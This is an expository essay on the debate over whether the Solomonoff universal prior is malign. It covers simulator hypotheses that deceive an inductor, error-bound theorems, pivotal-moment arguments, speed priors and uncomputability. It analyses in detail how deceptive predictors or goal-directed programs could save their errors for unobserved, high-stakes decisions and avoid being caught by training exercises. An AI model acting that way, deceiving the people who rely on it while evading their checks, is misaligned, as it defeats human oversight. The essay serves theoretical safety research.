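nostalgebraist's argument in the comments under his question turns on who the victims are supposed to be. His correspondent had described agents trying to find out where they are in a multiverse of computable universes, weighted roughly as in the universal prior. nostalgebraist replied that in this picture the simulators are in the same position as everyone else. They too live inside some program and want to know which one. If they put misleading data into conspicuous channels, they spend their own resources to make the multiverse a place where beings like them are easily deceived.

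He argued that they would therefore choose a policy of not deceiving. If an agent's reasoning is typical, then deciding to manipulate others amounts to deciding that others will manipulate it. Suppose a deceiver spends $c$ preparing a deception and, if it succeeds, gains $g$ while the victim loses $d$. If everyone chooses the same policy and is the deceiver as often as the victim, deception is worthwhile only when $g$ is greater than $d + c$. A deceiver who gains only what the victim loses can't meet this condition.

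A lone defector might still hope to profit from everyone else's restraint. nostalgebraist argues that this won't work on victims who reason only about what simulators do in general, because they never examine particular civilizations and so won't notice that one has defected. This defense doesn't extend to an inductor that computes the prior exactly, because that inductor includes every program's output, including the defector's, in proportion to the program's weight.

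nostalgebraist accepts that the symmetry fails if an uncomputable inductor exists outside all the programs. Simulators inside them could deceive such an inductor without any risk of being in its position. He has other objections to that version of the argument, which concern whether the simulators could understand such an inductor at all. His appeal to symmetry is an argument about a community of computable reasoners. It is not an argument that the universal prior itself is benign.

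His correspondent replied that even some computable agents may be naive, using an approximation of the prior to estimate where they are and acting on the answer without asking whether someone had manipulated it. Large parts of the multiverse might contain powerful agents that arose without learning good decision theory. But to be worth deceiving, an agent would have to control something important and be clever enough to think of simulators but not clever enough to ignore blackmail. The correspondent thought it plausible that few such agents exist and that simulators therefore don't bother trying to deceive them.

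The two then largely agreed that perhaps nobody is manipulating the prior, but for different reasons. The correspondent argued that sensible agents know the danger and don't use the prior without checking it. nostalgebraist thought these agents might be able to use it without checks, because each could trust the others to reason the same way and not manipulate it. The correspondent accepted that this was possible.

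Naive inductors weaken the symmetry argument more than this agreement suggests. Simulators can choose their targets, so they could deceive only the inductors that don't reason as they do. This would keep sophisticated agents safe from one another while leaving naive ones unprotected. A civilization that never relies on the prior has nothing to lose from deceiving those who do. In Christiano's story, the simulators' physics is exceptionally simple in a model of computation that is natural to the inductor but not to them, so they have good evidence about whether they are the deceivers or the deceived. The symmetry would restrain them only if they chose the policy they would have wanted before they had that evidence.

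The argument also depends on nearly every civilization choosing restraint. Restraint alone would reduce the weight of the simulators' hypothesis by a factor of a trillion only if all but one civilization in a trillion complied.

### Refusing to be moved

An inductor might protect itself by being the kind of agent that simulators can't influence. Kosoy, in her exchange with Christiano, noted that the attack resembles an acausal bargain between the simulators and the AI, so decision theories that block such bargains might also block the attack. A participant in the discussion of Wyeth's post extended this idea, arguing that simulators have a reason to invade an agent's prior only if doing so would change the agent's behavior.

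The participant compared this to Newcomb's problem, which involves a predictor called Omega. Omega puts a large prize in a closed box only if it predicts that the player will take that box alone, leaving behind a second box with a small prize. Players who know they will take only the closed box can be almost certain that Omega has predicted this. Similarly, an agent that knows it would ignore simulators can be almost certain that none are targeting it.

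The participant also gave a rough formal version. Let $O$ be everything agent $A$ has observed, let $q$ be the real world, and let $q_{M,A}$ be a world in which simulator $M$ reproduces all of $A$'s observations to gain influence over it. $M$ is malign with respect to $A$ if

$$p(q \mid O) < p(q_{M,A} \mid O)$$

But $M$ will run the simulation only if it expects to gain influence. Given that $A$'s decisions ignore $M$, the participant set the right-hand side to zero, which reverses the inequality. Zero is too low, since $M$ might misjudge $A$ or act by mistake, but the probability could still be small. The simulators would move their effort to other inductors, so their hypothesis would lose weight for $A$'s data and $A$ would have little to refuse.

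The other participant objected that an agent cannot decide to ignore its own model of the world. To reason about a game with simulators, it must already have beliefs about its situation, and those beliefs come from the prior that may be malign. To the agent, malign hypotheses are "just beliefs about the way the world is." Even the conclusion that its beliefs are malign would be another belief. The objector suggested leaving out the simulators and imagining an agent whose world model suddenly predicts that most of its available actions will be disastrous. The agent has no separate source of information that could show the prediction is false.

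The first participant accepted that the decision theory needed for this kind of refusal has no exact formulation. The objector did not see what it would mean for an agent to ignore $M$ when making decisions. They did not resolve this point.

Refusal is more promising against threats and bribes than against ordinary false predictions, because it deters simulators only to the extent that the agent can recognize manipulation. An agent can have a policy of never obeying simulators who promise to punish it, and simulators who foresee this won't bother to threaten it. But simulators could instead make the agent predict that a dam will break unless someone opens the gates. An agent that ignored every such warning would also ignore the true ones, and if it acts on false warnings that it can't distinguish from true ones, simulators can foresee that and still have a reason to produce them.

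An agent may learn from experience to recognize some of it. Wyeth points out in the comments that an agent learns something when a promised reward fails to arrive. Threats can stay credible for longer, because an agent that always complies never finds out what would have happened if it had refused. His correspondent adds that the agent may discover a broken promise too late, after doing something irreversible such as handing over all its power.

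Matolcsi proposes a defense that does not depend on detecting manipulation. He thinks the people in his story were wrong to ask the Oracle for probabilities when they should have cared about expected value. Suppose a decision has a 99.9% chance of being in a simulation, where it affects one planet, and a 0.1% chance of being real, where it affects a billion planets. The real case then matters about a million times as much as the simulated one. An agent that weighs consequences this way will act almost as if the simulation did not exist, while still accepting that it is probably in one.

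Matolcsi applies the rule to himself. He thinks there is a decent chance that he is in a short simulation that will end with a message of thanks in the sky, but he would not bet $100 on seeing it, because the money would be worthless if he won. He makes an exception for simulators who offer something valuable in their own, larger universe. He thinks such an offer is a fair deal and should influence an agent's decisions.

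This defense requires the agent to know what it values. A commenter in another forum thread pointed out that an AI may still be learning this, for example by observing humans and inferring their goals. Simulators could then attack the learning process by making it seem likely that the beings the AI observes only pretend to be human and really have the simulators' values. Weighing outcomes by importance would not help, because the AI would be wrong about what was important.

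Another commenter replied that simulators can tamper only with what simulated AIs learn, so a real AI that gave no weight to simulation hypotheses would still learn the right values from real people. The commenter withdrew the objection after realizing that someone would have to formally define which hypotheses the AI should ignore.

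## Theorems that limit prediction error

An inductor can compare its predictions with what happens next, even if it cannot recognize manipulation. In 1978 Solomonoff proved that if an inductor's data come from a computable source, its total error is limited, however long it runs. The limit depends on the length of the true hypothesis and holds whatever else the prior contains, including simulators.

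The source may be random, as long as some program can compute its probabilities. Write $\mu(1 \mid x)$ for the true probability that the next bit is a 1 after the data $x$, and $M(1 \mid x)$ for the inductor's. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the true hypothesis, including its location cost. The theorem is then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(M(1 \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(1 \mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big] \le \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)$$

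Here $x_{<t}$ is the data before step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the data that the source might produce. A companion result uses log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to what actually happened. On average, the inductor's total log loss exceeds that of someone who knows the true probabilities by at most $K(\mu)$ bits. (Some versions of the prior add a fixed constant to both limits, which the examples below ignore.)

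### One term in the sum

The proof is short. Take data that are not random, so that the true hypothesis is a single program of $\ell$ bits that prints them. The data never contradict this program, so its weight of $2^{-\ell}$ stays in the sum for $M(x)$ forever, and $M(x)$ never falls below $2^{-\ell}$. Now multiply together the probabilities $p_t$ that the inductor gave to the bits that came up. The product is at least $M(x)$. Taking logarithms gives

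$$\sum_t -\log_2 p_t \;\le\; -\log_2 M(x) \;\le\; \ell$$

For a random source, the true hypothesis contributes $2^{-K(\mu)}\mu(x)$ to the sum, and the same steps limit the excess log loss to $K(\mu)$ bits. Hutter (2007) derives the limit this way in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*. The squared-error form also requires Pinsker's inequality, by which the expected excess log loss for a single bit, measured with natural logarithms, is at least twice the squared gap between the two probabilities.

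Sterkenburg gives a more general version with an equally short proof. On every finite sequence, the inductor's log loss exceeds that of any predictor in the mixture by at most minus the logarithm of that predictor's weight. This holds even when the predictor is incorrect and the source is uncomputable.

The two programs from the start, one of 10 bits and one of 13, together led the inductor to assign a probability of 8/9 to a 1. If the 13-bit program is true and the next bit is a 0, the inductor gave the actual bit a probability of 1/9 and loses about 3.2 bits. This loss equals minus the logarithm of the true program's share of the weight before the error. Afterward the true program has all the weight, and the inductor makes no more errors. From any moment on, the total loss is at most minus the logarithm of the true hypothesis's share at that moment.

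### What a thousand bits allow

If the true hypothesis is 1,000 bits long, the total squared error is at most about 347. Each probability that is wrong by ten percentage points adds 0.01 to this total, so an inductor could make at most about 34,700 errors of that size.

The log-loss limit is stricter about confident errors:

| Probability given to what actually happened | Loss per error | Errors that fit in 1,000 bits |
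|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 1,000 |
| 10% | 3.3 bits | 301 |
| 1% | 6.6 bits | 150 |
| One in a million | 19.9 bits | 50 |

The figure of 150 also follows from the weights. Each time the inductor gives the true outcome a probability of only 1%, at least 99% of the remaining weight is removed, so the true hypothesis's share grows at least a hundredfold. If that share starts at $2^{-1000}$, or about $10^{-301}$, it reaches at least about 9% after 150 such errors. Another such error is then impossible, because the inductor gives the true outcome at least that probability.

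Simulators can use only part of the 1,000 bits, because an inductor that starts out ignorant of its world also makes errors while learning. Hutter notes that for most sources any predictor must make errors in proportion to the description length. By the time of an important decision, the data will have ruled out most programs, and the remaining allowance depends on how far the simulators are still ahead of the true hypothesis. A lead of 40 bits allows six errors at the 1% level. The 400-bit lead in Christiano's illustration of cameras and high-energy events allows 60.

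A single program can't make all of these errors either, because it loses all its weight once it prints a wrong bit. To cause several errors in a row, simulators would need some of their programs to keep printing correct bits until a later error. They might send the false bit through channels with 99% of their weight and the correct bit through the rest, then repeat the split among the channels that printed the correct bit.

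Six errors could still be enough to cause serious harm, because the theorem limits how many errors occur but not when they occur. In Hutter's words, total bounds of this kind "give no guarantee on the next instance". An inductor might predict a billion bits almost perfectly and then be confidently wrong about the bit that determines whether a city evacuates.

Hutter also derives a limit on the loss from decisions. The loss at each step ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 is the worst possible result. If someone who knew the true probabilities would lose nothing, an inductor with a 1,000-bit true hypothesis has an expected total loss of at most about 1,386 over its lifetime. That would be a good result for an inductor that recommends films, where a loss of 1 is a wasted evening, but if the worst result is a dam breaking above a city, even a total loss of 1 is unacceptable.

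### Wentworth's review

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth made the best-known case that the theorem undermines Christiano's argument, in a review of Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. Xu had argued that simulators can sacrifice accuracy in worlds they don't care about to gain influence in worlds they do. Wentworth answered that this gains them nothing in the long run, and that they have "zero degrees of freedom" to use for influence. In any computable world, Solomonoff induction eventually predicts as well as the best program. Simulators who push a prediction away from the truth do worse than that program and lose their weight, however short their own program is.

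Wentworth inferred that the problem must go away if people give an inductor enough data before asking it for output. He added that nobody can calculate how much is enough, because the limit on prediction error contains an uncomputable constant.

He then asked how this could fit with the detailed stories about scheming simulators. His answer was that the theorem assumes a computable source, and the inductor is not computable. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a world that contains a second inductor, or one whose future depends on what the inductor outputs. The second case always applies to AIXI, the theoretical agent that acts on a universal prior, because its actions affect its later data. It also applies to a forecaster whose predictions are self-fulfilling. For example, if depositors trust an inductor that predicts a bank's collapse, they withdraw their money and the bank collapses. Simulators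 who arranged that forecast would lose no weight, because it came true.

On this view, Solomonoff induction is malign only in particular environments, and having simulators among the hypotheses is not enough to make it so. Wentworth went further and expected the problem to disappear by itself once researchers know how to build predictors that can reason about worlds containing the predictors themselves.

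Sterkenburg's version of the theorem complicates this diagnosis, because it holds on every sequence, including one that the inductor's own forecasts helped produce. Wentworth's most extreme example is a world that runs a copy of the inductor and always does the opposite of what it predicts. The inductor's best guess is then always wrong, while a coin toss would be right half the time. But a predictor that always assigns 50% loses exactly one bit per step, and the inductor's total loss can exceed that predictor's by at most a fixed amount. The inductor must therefore soon assign its wrong guesses probabilities barely above 50%.

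So the limit on error still holds in such worlds, but it is no longer much of a guide to harm. If an inductor predicts a bank's collapse and the prediction causes the collapse, the inductor has made no error. The theorem compares predictors only on the sequence that occurred, not on the one that would have occurred if the inductor had forecast something else.

### Errors that nobody observes

Christiano replied by assuming that some important decisions never produce feedback and that simulators can recognize them. The simulators then deviate only on those decisions and predict honestly everywhere else. His reply did not depend on predictions that change the world.

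The sum in the theorem includes only predictions that the inductor later checks against data. Suppose a city asks what would happen if it opened a dam's gates, and simulators make the inductor predict a disastrous flood. The city keeps the gates shut, so no data ever contradict the prediction. The simulators lose no weight and can do the same next time.

The same reply applies to Wentworth's proposal to supply enough data first. For a fixed stream of observations from a computable source, the inductor's errors eventually become small and stay small. But simulators can wait until people start to rely on the inductor before deviating, so no amount of data chosen in advance is certain to be enough.

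Christiano agreed with Wentworth that the malignity of the prior isn't important if an inductor gets feedback on every important decision and its users have time to recover from a catastrophe after getting that feedback. He was less persuaded that a better treatment of self-reference would deal with the remaining cases. He suggested that the problem would look identical if one replaced Solomonoff induction with a reflective oracle, a theoretical device that can answer questions about programs that consult the same device.

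Wentworth liked the emphasis on feedback but understood it more broadly, as depending on whether people can tell which decision is correct. If they can, they can add examples to the training data, which will rule out any simulators who would have deviated on them. Because the feedback needn't arrive during use, he did not think catastrophes were central. He thought the difficult case was a class of decisions that simulators can recognize and for which people don't know the right answer.

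Christiano answered that knowing the right answers isn't enough, because people also have to find the inputs to train on. They could use adversarial training, in which developers search in advance for inputs that make a system misbehave and correct it on those. Or they could wait for mistakes during use, which works only if none is catastrophic. If a catastrophe is possible and the advance search fails, people may die the first time the system meets a bad input, even if they could have judged that input correctly.

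How much training helps depends on whether simulators can distinguish an exercise from the real decision. If one real decision is mixed with 1,000 exercises that look the same to them, simulators who deviate every time will almost certainly reveal themselves in an exercise first, and those who deviate once, at random, have a 1 in 1,001 chance of choosing the real decision. But simulators with an exact copy of the inductor's history may know which occasion is real, in which case the exercises don't test how they would behave in the real decision.

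### Whether a deviation needs extra code

Xu discusses an argument that honest predictors should dominate because the universal prior favors them before any data arrive. According to this argument, a program that predicts the first $N$ bits correctly and then turns malign must be more complicated than one that keeps predicting correctly.

The argument works for programs with a built-in switch, and Hutter calculates how well it works. After $n$ consecutive 1s, the inductor gives a 0 a probability of about $2^{-K(n)}$, ignoring a constant factor, where $K(n)$ is the number of bits needed to specify $n$. This is because a program that prints $n$ 1s and then a 0 has to specify $n$, unlike a program that prints 1s forever. For most values of $n$, the probability is at most about $1/n$.

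The inductor assigns a higher probability to a break in the pattern at step $n$ when $n$ is easy to describe. If a typical number near a million takes 25 bits to describe and $2^{20}$ takes only 10, the inductor assigns about 33,000 times as much probability to a break at step $2^{20}$ as at an ordinary step nearby. Hutter finds this odd but not completely absurd, since people did expect software to fail on January 1, 2000. The limit on total error prevents the inductor from often assigning a high probability to breaks that don't happen.

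Xu replies that the simulators' programs contain no switch, because the plan to deviate comes from the inhabitants. Deleting the switch from a program that has one would leave a shorter, honest predictor. The simulators' programs have nothing comparable to delete. Making one honest would require adding instructions that detect the deviation and replace it with the right bit, so the honest version is longer.

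A weaker form of the argument still holds, because not every civilization that learns to predict an inductor will deviate. If only one in 32 does, as Cohen guessed, and the civilizations otherwise have equal weight, honest simulators outweigh malign ones by 31 to 1, and the malign ones control about 3% of the prediction. This limit depends on an estimate of what civilizations want, not on the length of an added instruction, and Christiano expected a larger fraction to deviate.

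### Moments simple enough to single out

In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, Wyeth points out that a complete hypothesis about a simulated Predictoria has to specify when Adversaria intervenes. An inductor in Predictoria would therefore expect interventions mainly after what he calls pivotal moments, which have short descriptions and matter to Adversaria.

Such moments have to become rare because there are few short descriptions. Fewer than $2^{20}$ strings are shorter than 20 bits, so they can single out at most about a million moments in all of history. Ten years contain about 315 million seconds. If each second counts as a moment, at most one in 300 can have a description that short, and over a thousand years at most one in 30,000. Each pivotal moment that passes without an intervention is evidence against the hypotheses that predicted one then. Wyeth concludes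 that the inductor should eventually learn that it isn't in a simulation that anyone interferes with.

He considers this conclusion "pretty cut and dry" but does not think it answers Christiano. The description lengths of successive moments grow very slowly, so fear of Adversaria could influence Predictoria for many years, particularly around important moments.

The inductor learns more slowly when the simulators are more patient. Suppose their hypotheses start with odds of 99 to 1 over the true one. If half of their remaining weight deviates at each pivotal moment, the odds fall to about 1 to 10 after ten such moments. If only 1% deviates each time, the odds are still about 90 to 1 after ten moments, and it takes more than 450 to make them even.

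False alarms can continue even longer when the inductor gives them a low probability. An inductor that gives an intervention a probability of one in a thousand loses only 0.0014 bits when nothing happens, so a limit of 1,000 bits allows about 690,000 such false alarms. If the threatened punishment is severe enough, the simulators may be able to change a decision even with a probability this low.

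In a passage that Wyeth quotes, Dai describes how simulators could keep their simulations from losing weight over time. Once an intervention is over, they can stop that simulation and use the computers to start another, based on a Predictoria in which nobody has interfered. Dai argues that the combined weight of the simulations then doesn't decrease relative to the real Predictoria, however many uneventful observations accumulate.

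But the new simulations add no weight to the prior. Programs that read from them were in the sum before the inductor saw any data, even if the simulations occur late in Adversaria's history. When some of the simulators' programs print a wrong bit, the simulators' total weight falls relative to that of the true hypothesis, and this relative weight can never rise again. Reusing the computers does let simulators run more simulations with limited hardware. They can also save most of their weight for late interventions, which makes the decline slow.

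Wyeth's argument is therefore strongest against simulators who interfere often and in ways the inductor can see. It offers little protection when the first pivotal moment is also the most important one, because the inductor has had no earlier, lower-stakes moments to learn from.

### An inductor with limits on length and time

A commenter on Wyeth's post prefers to think about a finite, computable inductor. It considers only programs that are $N$ bits long, gives them equal starting weight, and stops any that run for more than $T$ steps.

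Simple predictors still have an advantage. If a predictor needs only $K$ bits, the other $N-K$ bits can take any value without affecting it. So $2^{N-K}$ of the $2^N$ programs implement that predictor, which gives it a fraction $2^{-K}$ of the weight, as in the universal prior. The commenter says that most of the useful properties of Solomonoff induction carry over, including a limit on error.

*From SLT to AIT NN generalisation out of distribution*, a post from the AI interpretability company Goodfire, proves that the inductor's total log loss is at most that of any efficient predictor in the set plus that predictor's description length. The programs output probabilities instead of definite bits, so an imperfect program can stay in use after an outcome it gave low probability. Changing the reference machine adds only the length of a translator to the bound, provided the new machine has enough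 time and memory. The bound holds for any choice of questions, even if real decisions look nothing like the training examples.

This guarantee is weaker than Solomonoff's, because there may be no program in the set that can compute the true probabilities in time. For example, if an efficient predictor is 3,000 bits long and its loss per bit of data is a thousandth of a bit higher than that of the true probabilities, the limit on the inductor's excess loss over a megabyte is 3,000 bits plus 8,000 for the predictor's own excess loss. Over a gigabyte, the second figure grows to 8 million, while Solomonoff's limit stays the same.

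Under Wyeth's post, another participant objected that a limit on running time would usually exclude our universe, because simulating it takes an enormous amount of computation. The objector argued that the inductor's programs would then be whatever a brute-force search found, rather than descriptions of reality, and that the winning program might be a compact learning algorithm, perhaps with its own goals. The proponent was content with any computable predictor that worked well, and noted that most science outside particle physics also consists of efficient approximations. When the objector asked how anyone could know that the programs would generalize well and have no goals, the proponent pointed to the limit on error.

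The objector replied that a program with goals can wait indefinitely before making a false prediction that serves them. It can also make false predictions about options that nobody is likely to choose. The objector offered to pay perhaps $400 for a post explaining how limits on error could exclude such programs. The proponent repeated that the limit covers the inductor's total error over all data points. The objector already knew this, and answered that goal-directed programs also predict very well on average, so they can stay far below the limit and choose their few errors carefully.

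The objector is right that the limit excludes a long series of observed errors but not a single error at a well-chosen moment. That doesn't show that goal-directed programs would have much weight in a finite inductor, and the proponent had a separate reason to doubt that they would. If a general learner has to contain or discover a good predictor and then run it, the predictor by itself should almost always be shorter.

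The objector thought that a moderately complex world could easily have a longer description than many general learners. But a learner also loses weight through the errors it makes while learning. Suppose the best direct predictor is a million bits long and a general learner is 5,000. If the learner's assumptions are no better suited to the world than the inductor's, it may lose about a million bits while learning, which would erase its lead. If they are better suited and it loses only 900,000, it finishes 95,000 bits ahead. The limit on the inductor's error would then allow about 14,000 predictions in which the inductor gave the truth a probability of only 1%, whether or not the learner had any goals.

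## Uncomputability and self-reference

nostalgebraist's objection, from August 2024, is that simulators live inside programs and so can neither compute the universal prior nor simulate anyone who uses it. Defenders of Christiano's argument answered that simulators could manage with an approximation. Whether they could depends on how well anyone can approximate the prior, and on what happens when a predictor belongs to the world it predicts.

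### A prior that simulators can influence but not use

nostalgebraist takes Christiano's simulators to be searching computable universes, where people can use at most a computable procedure that resembles the universal prior. That leaves the simulators with two priors to think about. Their own program is part of the sum that defines the universal prior, so whatever they print affects it, but they can't work out what anyone would do with it. They can work out what people would do with the computable procedure, but that procedure might not give their program any weight.

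He also gives a reason to expect that it won't. A practical procedure has to return answers in a finite time, so it must give up on programs that take too long. A sensible designer would also favor fast programs among those that finish in time, so that if time runs short, most of the programs left out will be ones that had little weight anyway. Researchers call this a speed prior. The simulators' program would do badly under it because, before printing its first useful bit, the program has to compute a universe, including irrelevant galaxies, until life evolves, and then keep running while the inhabitants simulate someone else's universe.

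The effect can be large. Suppose a speed prior halves a program's weight every time its running time doubles. A 128-bit program that runs for $10^{100}$ steps then counts as 332 bits longer, or 460 bits in all, while a 400-bit program that runs for a trillion steps counts as 440 bits. The 128-bit program goes from 272 bits ahead under the universal prior to 20 bits behind under the speed prior.

Simulators expect people to adopt the procedure because it works well in practice, and it works well partly because it ignores programs like theirs. nostalgebraist concludes that simulators can't reason about the universal prior well enough to use their influence over it, and that they can't influence something like a speed prior, which they can reason about.

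But a preference for speed does not necessarily favor the truth. The true hypothesis may also have to compute a universe from its beginning, which is far too slow for any practical procedure. A fast, rough predictor that describes neither the inductor's universe nor the simulators' would probably win. A preference for speed still penalizes the simulators' program more than the true hypothesis, because that program has to run their own universe as well as whatever they compute about the inductor's.

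One commenter, who defended Christiano's argument at length, denied that every method of induction favors fast computations. Physicists accept theories that would take impossibly long to simulate in full. They judge these theories by reasoning about them and calculating the few consequences they can. An inductor that worked the same way could take a slow program seriously without running it.

### A universe that runs a copy of itself

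nostalgebraist has a further objection that applies even if the procedure gives the simulators' program some weight. To see what the procedure will predict, the simulators would have to simulate a universe in which a computer runs their own program. Inside that copy of their universe, copies of the simulators are running the same simulation, and so on without end.

Each copy runs more slowly than the universe that contains it, because the outer universe also has to compute its galaxies and all the other programs the procedure considers. Suppose, generously, that the copy advances one step for every 1,000 steps of the original. Before choosing the bit that their program prints at step $10^{18}$, the simulators want to see how people will react to it. But their simulation doesn't reach that step until their own universe reaches step $10^{21}$, long after the program has printed the real bit.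 Better computers would shorten the delay but couldn't remove it, since a universe always contains something besides the simulation of itself.

nostalgebraist allows that simulators might infer what the procedure will do instead of simulating it. For finding an output channel, that could be easy, because people who have read from a channel once will probably read from it again. Deciding what to print is harder. It requires forecasts about a world that the simulation hasn't reached yet, perhaps over a very long period.

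He saw a more general difficulty behind both objections. When a process searches through a large collection, a single member of the collection can hardly steer the search. If one member understood the whole search well enough to steer it, we could discard the others and consult only that one. He admitted that this is not quite right, because a member might know enough to steer the search without knowing enough to replace it. The malignity argument needs such a gap between using the prior and understanding it well enough to control it. He thought the whole dispute depended on whether this gap exists, and he had not seen anyone address that question.

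The slowdown affects only part of Christiano's story, because simulators mainly have to reproduce the data from the inductor's camera, which doesn't record the inductor's calculations. They can simulate the surrounding world without running a copy of themselves, at least until one of the inductor's predictions changes what the camera records. After that, they also need to know the inductor's predictions. But an inductor that has learned its world well makes predictions close to the true probabilities, which simulators can estimate from the world. The estimate may be too rough if tiny differences in the inductor's output have large effects on its later data.

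The same observation helps with universes that no program can simulate completely. A commenter imagined an ordinary universe that follows computable laws, except that an app suddenly appears on someone's phone and instantly gives the best prediction of the next bit of any file. Simulators could compute that universe exactly until someone first used the app, which is also when Steiner thought an inductor would be most exposed.

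### Steering without simulating

The defender of Christiano's argument thought the gap nostalgebraist asked for was very common, because almost any task, including predicting the next bit, can be done by many algorithms with very different efficiency. Simulators only need a way to predict the inductor that is more efficient than the inductor's own method.

The defender imagined being one of ten experts advising a government on a decision. An expert can gain influence by guessing how the government will decide whom to trust and where the other experts are weak. The expert doesn't need copies of the government and the other nine experts to practice on.

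Another commenter pointed out that the other nine experts can do the same. To predict the outcome, each expert has to predict what all the others will do, unless one is much better at this than the rest, in which case only that one can steer the decision. The defender accepted both cases and argued that one superior expert is already an example of what nostalgebraist found hard to imagine. If no expert is superior, the defender argued, they are playing a game in which everyone moves at once, and some people play such games better than others even though each player has to think about the rest.

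A third participant suggested a puzzle in which people can reason about each other without a regress. Several people, all perfectly good at geometry, have to find the volume of a pyramid. Each receives different measurements and knows what kind of information the others have. Their answers depend only on the facts they have, so each person can work out who will calculate the volume exactly and who can give only upper and lower limits, without modeling anyone's thoughts. The participant speculated that simulators could skip the details in the same way, by reasoning about which kinds of universes are common and what capable beings in them would do, but knew of no proof that this is possible.

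The defender conceded that an inductor that already made the best possible use of its computing power should be safe, since no program inside it could predict better than the alternatives. Real algorithms are rarely that good, but the concession implies that the danger depends on how efficiently the simulators reason about the inductor's world compared with the inductor itself. If they reason less efficiently, they can't improve its predictions.

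Some commenters thought that a good enough approximation of the universal prior would let simulators influence it again. One way to approximate the prior is to run the first $N$ programs for $N$ steps each, with $N$ as large as possible. On any computer that humans could build, programs that contain civilizations would contribute nothing, because none would have time to print anything. In a universe with vastly more computing power, $N$ could be large enough for those programs to finish, and their inhabitants' messages would affect the result. The commenter who worked this out ended up agreeing with Christiano, which they had not expected.

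Another commenter expected simulators to have only crude influence. For example, simulators might make their preferred moral standards very clear, in case someone with cosmopolitan values ever simulates their universe. The commenter saw no clear way for them to manipulate the prior precisely. Christiano's argument requires much more than crude influence, since his simulators have to match an inductor's data bit by bit before they deviate.

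### Errors that may not stay small

More broadly, the defender argued that nostalgebraist misunderstood the purpose of idealized models. Theorists often solve a simplified problem and then correct for the most important differences from reality. Computer scientists, for instance, learn a lot about how fast programs run by studying the slowest possible case. Similarly, a theorist can assume that competent simulators will approximate the prior well, and can therefore model their approximation as exact.

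nostalgebraist answered with a distinction from applied mathematics. Suppose a system is easy to analyze except for one small complication, whose size is $\varepsilon$. In a regular perturbation problem, the behavior of the system approaches the simple case as $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, so ignoring the complication causes only a small error. In a singular perturbation problem, any complication at all, however small, makes an important difference.

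The air around a person's body is an example of a singular problem. Air has very little internal friction, but it still sticks to the skin and forms a thin, slow-moving layer, which has a large effect on how quickly the body loses heat. With less friction, the layer would be thinner, but it wouldn't disappear. A theory that assumes zero friction has air sliding freely over the skin, so it leaves out the layer and gets the heat loss badly wrong.

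nostalgebraist thinks the universal prior is a singular problem because of self-reference. If programs could compute the prior exactly, the prior inside each program would be the same as the one outside, and there would be only one thing to study. If they can only approximate it, the approximation inside a program is a different object. That approximation considers programs of its own, which contain still rougher approximations, and so on down. The behavior at the top depends on the whole series, and he did not know whether the series settles down or what it settles to.

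He also doubted that the errors would be small. No single program can approximate the universal prior arbitrarily closely by the time a decision is due. If every program could query the prior, the weighted sum of those more powerful programs would no longer be the universal prior.

The defender agreed that this was the crux. If the problem is singular in the relevant way, Christiano's argument doesn't really work. But many problems with an endless regress can be handled with rough models at the deeper levels. A chess program has to consider its opponent, who is considering the program's replies, and no computer can follow this to the end. Some chess programs assume that both sides play at random after a certain point, and they play quite well. The defender thought it likely, but far from certain, that simulators could do something similar.

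The two sides would need to establish how much error each level of approximation passes on to the next. Suppose each level adds an error of 1%. If it also passes on half of the error from the level below, the total error at the top is at most 2%, however many levels there are. If it passes on all of that error, 100 levels are enough for the errors to add up to 100%. Chess resembles the first case because a mistake about a distant move usually matters less than a mistake about the next one. Nobody in the exchange showed which case applies to simulators.

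The defender noted that one can avoid the uncomputable prior by starting from a finite set of programs that always finish. Such a set could still include programs that simulate universes with clever inhabitants, and the inductor would have only the weaker guarantee that applies to finite inductors. This answers the objection that nobody could use the prior, but simulators would still have to predict an inductor that runs their own program.

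### Approximations without a known error

Mathematicians have studied the approximation of the universal prior for its own sake, and most of their results favor nostalgebraist. A commenter suggested that someone could, in a clear sense, use the prior, because a running total approaches it from below. nostalgebraist was not convinced, because nobody can know how close that total is at any finite time.

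Predictions are harder to approximate than the prior itself because each one is a ratio of weights, which can rise or fall even though the running totals only rise. Suppose the totals are 3 units for a 1 and 1 unit for a 0, which makes a 1 75% likely. If a slow program then adds 5 units to the total for 0, the probability of a 1 falls to 33%. Another slow program might raise it again.

Leike and Hutter proved in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) that no method can approach these predictions from below. Sterkenburg gives a simpler proof. If such a method existed, we could use it to build a sequence that starts with 1s and continues with 1s until the method confirms that the inductor gives another 1 a probability above one half. This must happen eventually, because the inductor learns the sequence of all 1s. We then add a 0 instead, go back to adding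 1s until the method confirms the same thing again, and repeat this forever. A program could carry out these steps, so the sequence is computable and the inductor ought to learn it. But the inductor never learns it, because it gives a 1 a probability above one half every time a 0 comes.

The inductor's predictions are therefore only limit-computable, meaning that some program produces estimates that converge to the right value. A later estimate may still be worse than an earlier one. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) compares such a program to an "anytime algorithm", which one can stop at any moment for a preliminary answer.

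Sterkenburg explains that stopping is also a problem. If a program decides when to stop, the result is an ordinary computable predictor, which can't learn every computable pattern. If no program can decide when to stop, the prior is not within practical reach after all. So Putnam's conflict between learning every computable pattern and being computable arises again. It also arises among predictors that can consult a device that solves some uncomputable problem.

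Sampling does not make prediction practical either. The reference machine, fed with coin tosses, prints strings with the probabilities that the universal prior gives them. But to predict from data, the inductor would have to discard every run whose output doesn't begin with those data. If the data have a prior probability of $2^{-1000}$, only one run in $2^{1000}$ would be usable.

Neth's *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* adds that different approximations may never agree. Two versions of the universal prior based on different reference machines almost certainly converge as data accumulate, because neither rules out anything that the other allows. But every computable predictor gives a probability of zero to some computable sequence, and different predictors can rule out different sequences. For example, one predictor might treat all data as fair coin tosses, while another gives even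 odds to fair coin tosses and an endless row of 0s. After 20 zeros, the second predictor gives a probability of almost 100% to the next bit being 0, while the first still gives it 50% and always will. In some cases, one predictor must even give some probability to more shared evidence driving the two toward complete disagreement.

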